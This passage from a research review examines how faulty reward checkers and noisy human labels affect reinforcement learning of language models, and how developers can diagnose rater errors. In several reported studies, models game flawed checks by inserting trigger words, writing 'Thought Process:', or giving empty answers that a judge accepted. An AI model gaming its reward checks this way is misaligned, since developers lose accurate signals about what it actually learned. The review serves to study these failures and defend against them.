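A checker that allows a 10% error around 79.637 accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. If it allows the error only upward, it accepts 79.6 to 87.6, so it makes fewer mistakes at the start. But Egashira and colleagues found that one-sided tolerances led to worse results than symmetric ones twice as wide, especially for OLMo. A model that can't work out the exact sum does best to aim for the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer with a symmetric tolerance but about 5% too high with a one-sided one.

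The effect of a rule also depends on how consistently it applies, which the researchers tested by making some rules fire only part of the time. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower than normal but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the rule, and training was close to ideal.

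The difference in reward between right and wrong answers may explain this. If the rule always fires, an answer containing "python" earns 1 point whether it is right or wrong. If the rule fires 80% of the time, a wrong answer containing the word earns 0.8 points on average and a right one still earns 1, so a right answer earns 0.2 points more. At 50%, it earns half a point more. By the same reasoning, a rater who accepts wrong answers containing a persuasive word half the time should do less harm than a program that accepts them every time.

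### When random errors only slow learning

Before this work, several researchers had concluded that reinforcement learning tolerates a lot of error in its rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that every right answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for error-free rewards. Training failed when 50% were reversed.

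Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain this kind of result with a single number:

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0. Reversing 40% of verdicts means accepting 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J = 0.2. J is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. In the simplest version of their model, with one type of right answer and one type of wrong answer, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

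−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. At zero there is no systematic change, and below zero wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

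They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. It solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

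The change of direction around zero is clear, but training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't establish that the noisy runs would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on grade-school mathematics by having smaller Qwen models write more answers per question. The loss of accuracy persisted, and the benefit of extra computing power shrank quickly.

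Even in theory, the claim holds only without a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the pull of the reward, so with the penalty, errors also lower the final accuracy.

### False positives and false negatives

The table's two rows with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are more dangerous than false negatives. But in the grade-school study, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives.

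Rad and colleagues' equation may reconcile them. Suppose a model gets 13 of 100 answers right. A checker that wrongly accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards 61 wrong answers along with the 13 right ones. A checker that wrongly rejects 70% of right answers rewards only 4 answers, all of them right. σ is smaller in the second case, so by the equation, learning is about 2.3 times as fast. Once the model gets more than half its answers right, the order reverses, because false negatives then affect more answers than false positives. The grade-school problems were probably easier for their models than the programming problems were for Rad and colleagues' model, which would explain the difference.

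With systematic errors, the asymmetry is much larger and doesn't depend on accuracy in this way. Systematic false negatives reward a model for avoiding whatever triggers them, and once it does, the checker judges its answers correctly. Systematic false positives reward the model for producing the trigger, and the more often it does, the less the checker can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

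J measured at the start of training can therefore mislead in both directions. J was close to 0 for the checker that rejected English, but the models learned. A rule that accepts a rare word leaves J close to 1, yet can lead to a plateau or a collapse. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but their formula gives all wrong answers the same chance of acceptance, so it can't represent a model that moves from one kind of wrong answer to another.

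Lv and colleagues' paper also contains an example of a systematic false positive. They trained Qwen with a reward that ignored the answer and counted phrases such as "First I need to". Each of 40 phrases earned 0.025 points, up to a total of 1. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, almost as high as with correct rewards, then declined as the model began to reconsider its reasoning again and again until it ran out of space before giving an answer. At first the phrases went with good reasoning, so their conditional advantage was presumably positive, but it did not stay positive.

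### Is noisy data harmless or destructive?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the claim that this kind of training is robust to noisy data. They studied errors in the answer key, which affect the reward even if the checker works perfectly. An earlier study had reported that a Qwen model trained on entirely wrong answers scored within 5 points of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers labeled wrong were right, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the checker had not recognized an equivalent form.

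Once the problems with right answers were removed, training on the remaining 12,769 gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct data, which was no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with database queries written by human annotators. They checked 600 of the pairs by hand and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the corrected pairs gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals. This is the most direct evidence in these studies about overseers' real mistakes, and the loss in accuracy from these errors was at least as large as with most of the artificial ones.

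The papers disagree partly because they describe similar losses differently. With 40% of questions reversed, Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500, which they consider small beside a gain of 67. With half the answer key wrong, the best method that Zhu and Kang tried lost a little over 3 points on the same test, which they consider serious.

The errors also differ in kind from random reversals, which don't favor any particular mistake. On each affected question in Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, the checker rejected every right answer and accepted one wrong answer that the model already tended to give. The model earned 149% more reward on this data than on correct data, because it was easy to keep making the same mistakes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the related point that a wrong label can influence training only if the model can produce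 an answer that matches it.

Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. Lv and colleagues found that reversed verdicts harmed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model much more than Qwen. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the answers were wrong, while Llama models often earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that robustness depends on how well a model's existing abilities fit the task.

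Some of Qwen's apparent robustness may come from test problems in its training data. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model specialized in mathematics gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. When researchers gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each test problem, it completed the text of 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Researchers still dispute the cause of the gains, but a good score on this test is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

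Cai and colleagues take a middle position, finding that random errors do real damage but that developers can correct for it if they know the error rates. One of their corrections needs only the rate of false negatives, which developers can estimate by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* corrects for randomly flipped rewards in a similar way. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues' correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the checker rejected certain formats, but raised it by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Zhu and Kang gave the method the true error rates for their data, and it still didn't help.

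### Occasional use of a correct checker

A developer may have a correct checker, such as a human expert or a much larger model, that is too expensive to use all the time. Egashira and colleagues simulated this by switching between the faulty checker and the correct one. Where the faulty checker alone had caused a plateau, using the correct one for one step in ten mostly turned the plateau into a delay. Where it had caused a collapse, the same share only slowed the decline, and the models needed the correct checker on every second step to avoid collapsing.

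In most cases, the faulty checker still ended up accepting every answer, because the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. All answers on steps with the faulty checker then earned the same reward, so the model learned only from steps with the correct checker. In a collapse, the model may learn too little from those steps as well. If it almost never gives a right answer, the correct checker gives nearly every answer the same reward of zero.

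Another approach is to trust only the checker's reliable verdicts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers checkers whose rejections are nearly always right but whose acceptances include many wrong answers. It recommends treating a rejected answer as a reliable counterexample and an accepted one as not yet refuted. How much a model can learn from rejections depends on how many failures the checker catches. Public tests for programming problems caught 82–91% of wrong programs, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones.

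### What the arithmetic experiments leave open

Egashira and colleagues' main results held up with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the researchers chose the triggers themselves, always on the same arithmetic task and usually one at a time. Real checkers have several faults, which can interact unpredictably. When the researchers combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", Qwen avoided the plateau because it was answering in Chinese and did not use the English word. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither rule had made it collapse alone.

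The experiments also used errors that depended mainly on how the model wrote its answer. A checker may instead be wrong about certain questions, as Zhu and Kang's answer key was, and the model can't change which questions it gets.

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes results with real checkers that fit the same pattern. In one study, a language-model judge tended to accept any answer that began like a piece of reasoning, and the model in training learned to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another study, a judge accepted empty answers, and five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into writing nothing. By contrast, incomplete software tests raised a model's training reward by about 8 points with almost no effect on its accuracy on new problems. The share of wrong programs those tests accepted did not grow over 800 steps, so the model did not learn to exploit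 the gaps in them.

A model that works on a task for hours has many more chances to find such gaps than one that writes a single answer. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for these long-running agents, but no study that had trained a model against one of the checkers and tracked the checker's errors.

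## Finding out which errors a group of overseers makes

Developers can average raters' labels, retrain the raters or change what the raters see. Which of these helps depends on why the labels are wrong, and developers can rarely tell why from the labels alone. They often measure how often raters agree, but agreement can be equally high whether the errors are harmless or serious.

### Two groups with the same agreement

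Suppose a group of raters shares a tendency toward one answer on every yes-or-no item, and each rater independently follows it 81.6% of the time. Two raters agree if both follow the tendency or both depart from it:

0.816² + 0.184² ≈ 70%

Two groups of overseers can both have 70% agreement even if one group's tendency is always right and the other's is wrong on a quarter of the items, perhaps because everyone in that group learned the same false rule. The figure is the same because agreement is calculated without using the right answer.

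| | Tendency always right | Tendency wrong on 25% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 70% | 70% |
| A single rater is right | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| A majority of 5 is right | 95.4% | 72.7% |
| A majority of 25 is right | over 99.9% | 75.0% |

However many raters vote, the second group stays wrong on 25% of the items.

Statistics that subtract chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, have the same limitation. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, kappa is 0.4 for both groups. These statistics can also be low when raw agreement is high. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of labels for errors in medical text, found low alpha alongside moderate to high raw agreement, partly because alpha treats rare and common labels differently. For example, if two raters each flag a random 5% of passages, they agree on 90.5% of passages, but their alpha is about zero.

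Low agreement also doesn't show who is wrong. In a laboratory test by Pandey and colleagues, three students sorted the same 800 tweets. Two of them had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, but only 0.48 and 0.46 with the third. The third student may have been careless, or the other two may have shared a misunderstanding.

Even knowing each rater's accuracy would not be enough, because the bias also depends on which cases the rater gets wrong. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated annotators who recorded side effects in a drug trial. The least accurate annotator made random errors, which shrank the drug's estimated effect on side effects to 0.62. A more accurate annotator missed side effects only among treated patients, which led to an estimate of 0.37 and made the drug look much safer than it was. Another missed them only in the control group, which led to a large overestimate of 1.43.

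The same problem affects AI raters, because developers usually test them against human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that an AI rater that repeats people's errors will agree with their labels, which limits every such test. Developers therefore need measurements that separate the causes of error.

| Measurement | Errors it can reveal | Typical sign | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
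| The same rater labels an item twice | Slips, lapses, close calls | Her answer changes | Average several labels, fix confusing controls |
| Items with known answers | Lapses, low effort | Wrong answers to easy questions | Add a lapse rate, pay for care, drop some raters |
| Response times | Inattention, as opposed to hard choices | Very fast answers to items that take time to read | Discount those answers |
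| Review with more time or information | Mistakes, perceptual errors | The reviewer changes labels in one direction | Teach the right rule, show raters what they missed |
| Randomly varied instructions or conditions | Shared errors | The average answer moves | Change the condition, or estimate the bias and subtract it |

### Asking the same rater twice

A rater who misclicks will probably answer correctly if asked again, but one who holds a false belief will probably repeat the error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 10 people compare the same chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

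If each person has a fixed preference and flips each answer with probability ε, they give the same answer twice with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². A repeat rate of 68% therefore implies a flip rate of 20%. But in the 29 comparisons where people had first called one answer only slightly better, they repeated their choice 17 times, which implies a flip rate of 29%. The other 46 comparisons imply a flip rate of about 15%.

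Slips and lapses should be about equally common on easy and hard comparisons, so the difference suggests that many reversals were close calls. With only 75 comparisons, though, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers responded by testing their models only on the strong preferences.

Existing datasets sometimes allow a rougher check without new labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where one annotator had rated answers to two similar requests. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs in a dataset called PRISM, and on roughly a third in another called PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified, because the requests were similar but not identical.

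Having raters label the same item twice can overstate their consistency if they remember their first answer, or understate it if they change their minds for good reasons. Raters can also repeat a mistake they firmly believe, so a high repeat rate doesn't show that their labels are correct.

### Questions with known answers

Developers can mix test questions with known answers, often called golden questions, into raters' work. An error on an easy one suggests that the rater wasn't paying attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good test question must have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. If careful raters split evenly on a question, developers can't use it to tell them from raters who are guessing. If raters can recognize test questions, they can make an effort only on those.

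Liu and colleagues tested this on 90 people recruited online. Each person made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two chatbot answers, and received a bonus for getting both test questions right. For half the participants, the test questions were ordinary comparisons on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular answer. The researchers then measured accuracy on the remaining seven comparisons.

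| Type of test question | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction to pick one answer | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of question separated better raters from worse ones. The gap was 4.1 points larger for the ordinary questions, but with 45 people in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. The explicit instructions also measured something slightly different, because they appeared in the user's request and named an answer at random. A rater who skipped the request but compared the two answers carefully would fail about half of them.

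Two questions are too few to judge one person. A person who guesses every answer by coin toss passes both a quarter of the time, and one who guesses only 10% of answers this way, the lapse rate Christiano and colleagues assumed, passes both 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

More questions help less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters can respond to the test. If a long test makes careful raters almost certain to pass, they can relax until they are only just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that, even with the best scheme for paying a bonus, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to

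1 / √(n × log n)

where n is the number of test questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 thus reduces the variance by a factor of about 4.5. If raters' effort stayed fixed, the variance would fall exponentially.

The main weakness of such questions is the source of the "known" answers. Liu and colleagues chose theirs with a reward model trained on human preferences. Where the model was most confident, it matched the existing labels over 90% of the time on most of six preference datasets. But a reward model can also be highly confident in an error that nearly all its raters shared, and a test built on that error would penalize the raters who answered correctly. Developers can avoid this by confirming the answers with an independent source. A test can then reveal mistakes too, though only on the subjects it covers.

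### What response times add

People usually decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the options are close. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological model of this called drift diffusion. A rater gathers noisy evidence, which drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap r. She chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold a in either direction. The model gives

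P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × r))

average decision time = a × tanh(a × r) / r

At r = 0, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a gap of 2ar. With a = 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Reward gap r | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
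| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

Beyond a gap of 2, choices barely change, but decision times keep falling. Times can therefore show how strongly someone prefers an option even when she always chooses it. If Y is +1 for one option and −1 for the other, then with a = 1 the gap is simply

r = average of Y / average decision time

Some lapses also leave this ratio unchanged. If a rater instantly tosses a coin for 10% of her answers, both averages shrink by a tenth, so the inferred gap stays the same. But if her mind wanders for a long time before each coin toss, the average time rises and the inferred gap is too small.

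Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but grows much more slowly when the method also uses how long each choice took. Their method also learned more accurate rewards in tests, including one on a dataset of roughly 500,000 generated images. However, they simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so the tests don't show how well that model describes real raters. Text adds another complication, because a long answer takes longer to read even when the choice is easy.

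Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, recorded real response times from thirty students. Each student made 30 choices between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each feature, such as the monthly fee. The best model using both response times and eye movements predicted 81.8% of held-out choices correctly, an improvement of 11.2% over the model that used choices alone. Response times without eye movements helped less. Only one of the three models that used them this way was significantly more accurate than the model that used choices alone.

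They also report that response times fell as the estimated difference between contracts grew. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their models used the response times to estimate those differences.

A fast answer can reflect a clear preference or a careless click, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The shortest response time they recorded was 1.01 seconds, hardly enough to read the twelve numbers that described a pair of contracts. Developers can combine response times with test questions to distinguish clear preferences from carelessness. Fast, correct answers to easy questions are expected, but a rater who answers everything quickly and often gets easy questions wrong is probably not reading the questions.

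Few language model developers can do this with existing data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the standard preference datasets do not record response times, although recording them would take very little work.

### Review with more time or information

None of these measurements reliably detects the errors of a careful rater who holds a false belief or can't see the decisive fact. To find those errors, someone has to check the work again with more knowledge or better evidence, as Zhu and Kang did when they corrected database queries by hand.

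Changing one thing at a time helps distinguish the kinds of error. If the original rater corrects her label after seeing a second camera angle, she probably made a perceptual error. If she corrects it after ten more minutes with the same evidence, she had too little time. If she keeps her answer but an expert can show that it breaks a known rule, she made a mistake.

Experts are not a perfect standard either. *Beyond Majority Vote* compared first-pass labels with reviews by medical experts and by fact-checkers, and found low agreement (measured by alpha) within each of the three groups. It recommends treating expert judgments as another view of the data, not the final truth. An expert's correction is most convincing when she can point to evidence for it.

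Asking raters to mark their evidence can also help separate misreading from differences in judgment. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that led them to call a post hateful or merely offensive. For each pair of annotators, it measured overlap by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number either highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5. Those annotators mostly noticed the same words but disagreed about how bad they were, so reading more carefully would probably not have changed their answers. They may still have understood the words differently, since two people can highlight the same sarcastic remark when only one of them recognizes the sarcasm.

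### Changing the conditions

Developers can find an error that nearly all raters make by randomly assigning raters to different conditions and comparing the groups' average answers, as Shaheen and colleagues did with slippery and firm ground. Measuring agreement within either group would not have revealed the shift in feedback.

If the change should not matter, such as reversing the order of two answers, any consistent shift in raters' judgments is a bias. If the change adds relevant information, the shift shows how much lacking that information affected their judgments. Random assignment is essential because raters who choose their own tasks or working hours may differ in other ways.

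Pandey and colleagues applied the same idea to slips by varying the order of tweets. To prevent slips, they recommend reminders and a schedule in which no category is absent for long. For mistakes, they recommend more examples, including near misses that show where the category ends.

This method can find only errors that differ between conditions. If every version of the instructions contains the same false claim, the averages will match even though all of them are wrong.

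### A reliability score for each rater

Many datasets record who gave each label, so an algorithm can estimate the raters' reliability while it learns the reward. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a score α to the Bradley–Terry formula for each rater k:

P(rater k chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k × (R(A) − R(B))))

A positive score means the rater tends to choose the output with the higher learned reward. A score near zero means her answers are unrelated to the reward, as they would be if she clicked at random. A negative score means she tends to choose the output with the lower reward, perhaps because she read the rating scale backwards. The algorithm can still use her labels by reversing them.

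The formula has two equally good solutions, because reversing the sign of every reward and every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether most raters are right or most are backwards. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the solutions by starting with equal scores and a reward of zero for everything, which lets the majority determine the direction of the first training step. They tested this on simulated groups of four raters, 200 times each.

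| Group | Learned the right direction | With a large random starting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

In groups of ten, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones.

The method also worked well on simulated robots. With one of four raters reversed, it succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. RIME, which filters individual labels, succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE almost never did. A rater who is consistently wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. On a walking task, the method scored 533 after 500 comparisons with two reliable raters, two random ones and one reversed one, but 263 when a third random rater replaced the reversed one.

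All these raters were simulated, and each had a single fixed score. A real rater may be reliable on cooking and unreliable on medicine.

The scores also can't show an error that every rater shares, because the learned reward includes it and every rater then looks reliable. In the example at the start of this section, a perfectly accurate newcomer to the second group would match the common tendency on only 75% of items, while everyone else matches it on 81.6%, so the newcomer would look like the least reliable rater.

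*JABER* (2026) tries to avoid such overconfidence when humans and AI judges label data together. It estimates both the probability that a label is correct and the probability that the judges share a persistent bias, and updates these estimates as judgments arrive. Agreement can therefore be evidence of a correct label or of a shared bias. But more agreement from judges with the same bias can't show which explanation is right without some outside evidence.

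### Correcting for a known flip rate

If errors really are random flips, developers can correct the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. Write L(A, B) for the ordinary loss when the label says that A beat B. If raters flip a share e of their answers, the corrected loss is

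((1 − e) × L(A, B) − e × L(B, A)) / (1 − 2e)

The second term subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels. Averaged over many labels, the corrected loss equals the loss on labels without flips. The denominator approaches zero as e approaches 50%, where the labels contain no information. Even at 40%, the correction multiplies the loss for the given label by three and subtracts twice the loss for the opposite label, so chance variation in the labels has a much larger effect.

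The correction requires the right value of e. If the true flip rate is ε, the corrected loss behaves on average as if the remaining flip rate were

(ε − e) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the true reward gap is 2 and raters flip 20% of their answers. The inferred gap then depends on the assumed rate.

| Assumed flip rate e | Remaining flip rate | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 1.3 |
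| 20% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 25% | −10% | 3.1 |
| 30% | −25% | Grows without limit |

If the assumed error rate is too low, the correction removes only part of the error. Setting the rate too high is riskier, because a few percentage points can turn a moderate preference into an unlimited one. According to the guide, rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise, but a wrong value within that range still makes a large difference.

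A single flip rate also fits decision errors poorly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the rate varies from item to item, but the algorithm then has to estimate many rates.

A test for lapses or repeated labels would not justify using this correction on an error that raters share. Suppose that 60% of raters choose the worse of two answers because it is longer. Correcting for an assumed 20% flip rate raises that share to 67%, which strengthens the wrong preference. If developers can identify the feature that misleads raters, they can penalize it directly, as Shapira and colleagues propose for agreement with false beliefs.

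### Strain as a possible shared error

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a shared error that most of these checks would miss. They suggest that stressful or distressing work may gradually lead raters to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical help. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and disturbing material could shift in the same direction.

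Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet collected data to test this hypothesis. They cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and none that strain has changed any particular chatbot's training data.

They use invented numbers to show how such a shift could matter. If raters are strained during 20% of their comparisons, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry model. At an optimization strength of 10, training would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3.

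Correlation between raters doesn't change this average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. For groups of n raters with correlation ρ, the number of independent raters is effectively smaller by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among such raters.

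Reward models are usually tested by how well they agree with held-out human labels, but this test would not reveal the problem if strained raters also produced those labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore suggest checking whether raters' preferences change within a work session, or after they have seen a lot of distressing material. The hypothesis would be less plausible if preferences stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the instructions and the version of the chatbot. Much of this analysis requires records that only the companies have.

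They also plan a pilot study with public models. The pilot would use 200 requests, half of them about trauma or loneliness, to compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It is meant to check whether their measures of comforting language are reliable. It is not meant to show whether strain causes such language, and it could hardly do so, because GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3.

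A more direct test would randomly assign raters to different working conditions and have them judge the same answers. If strain moved choices by 15 percentage points, about 90 independent labels in each group would make the difference twice its standard error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest such experiments but warn that they need ethical review, because exposing raters to distressing conditions could harm them.
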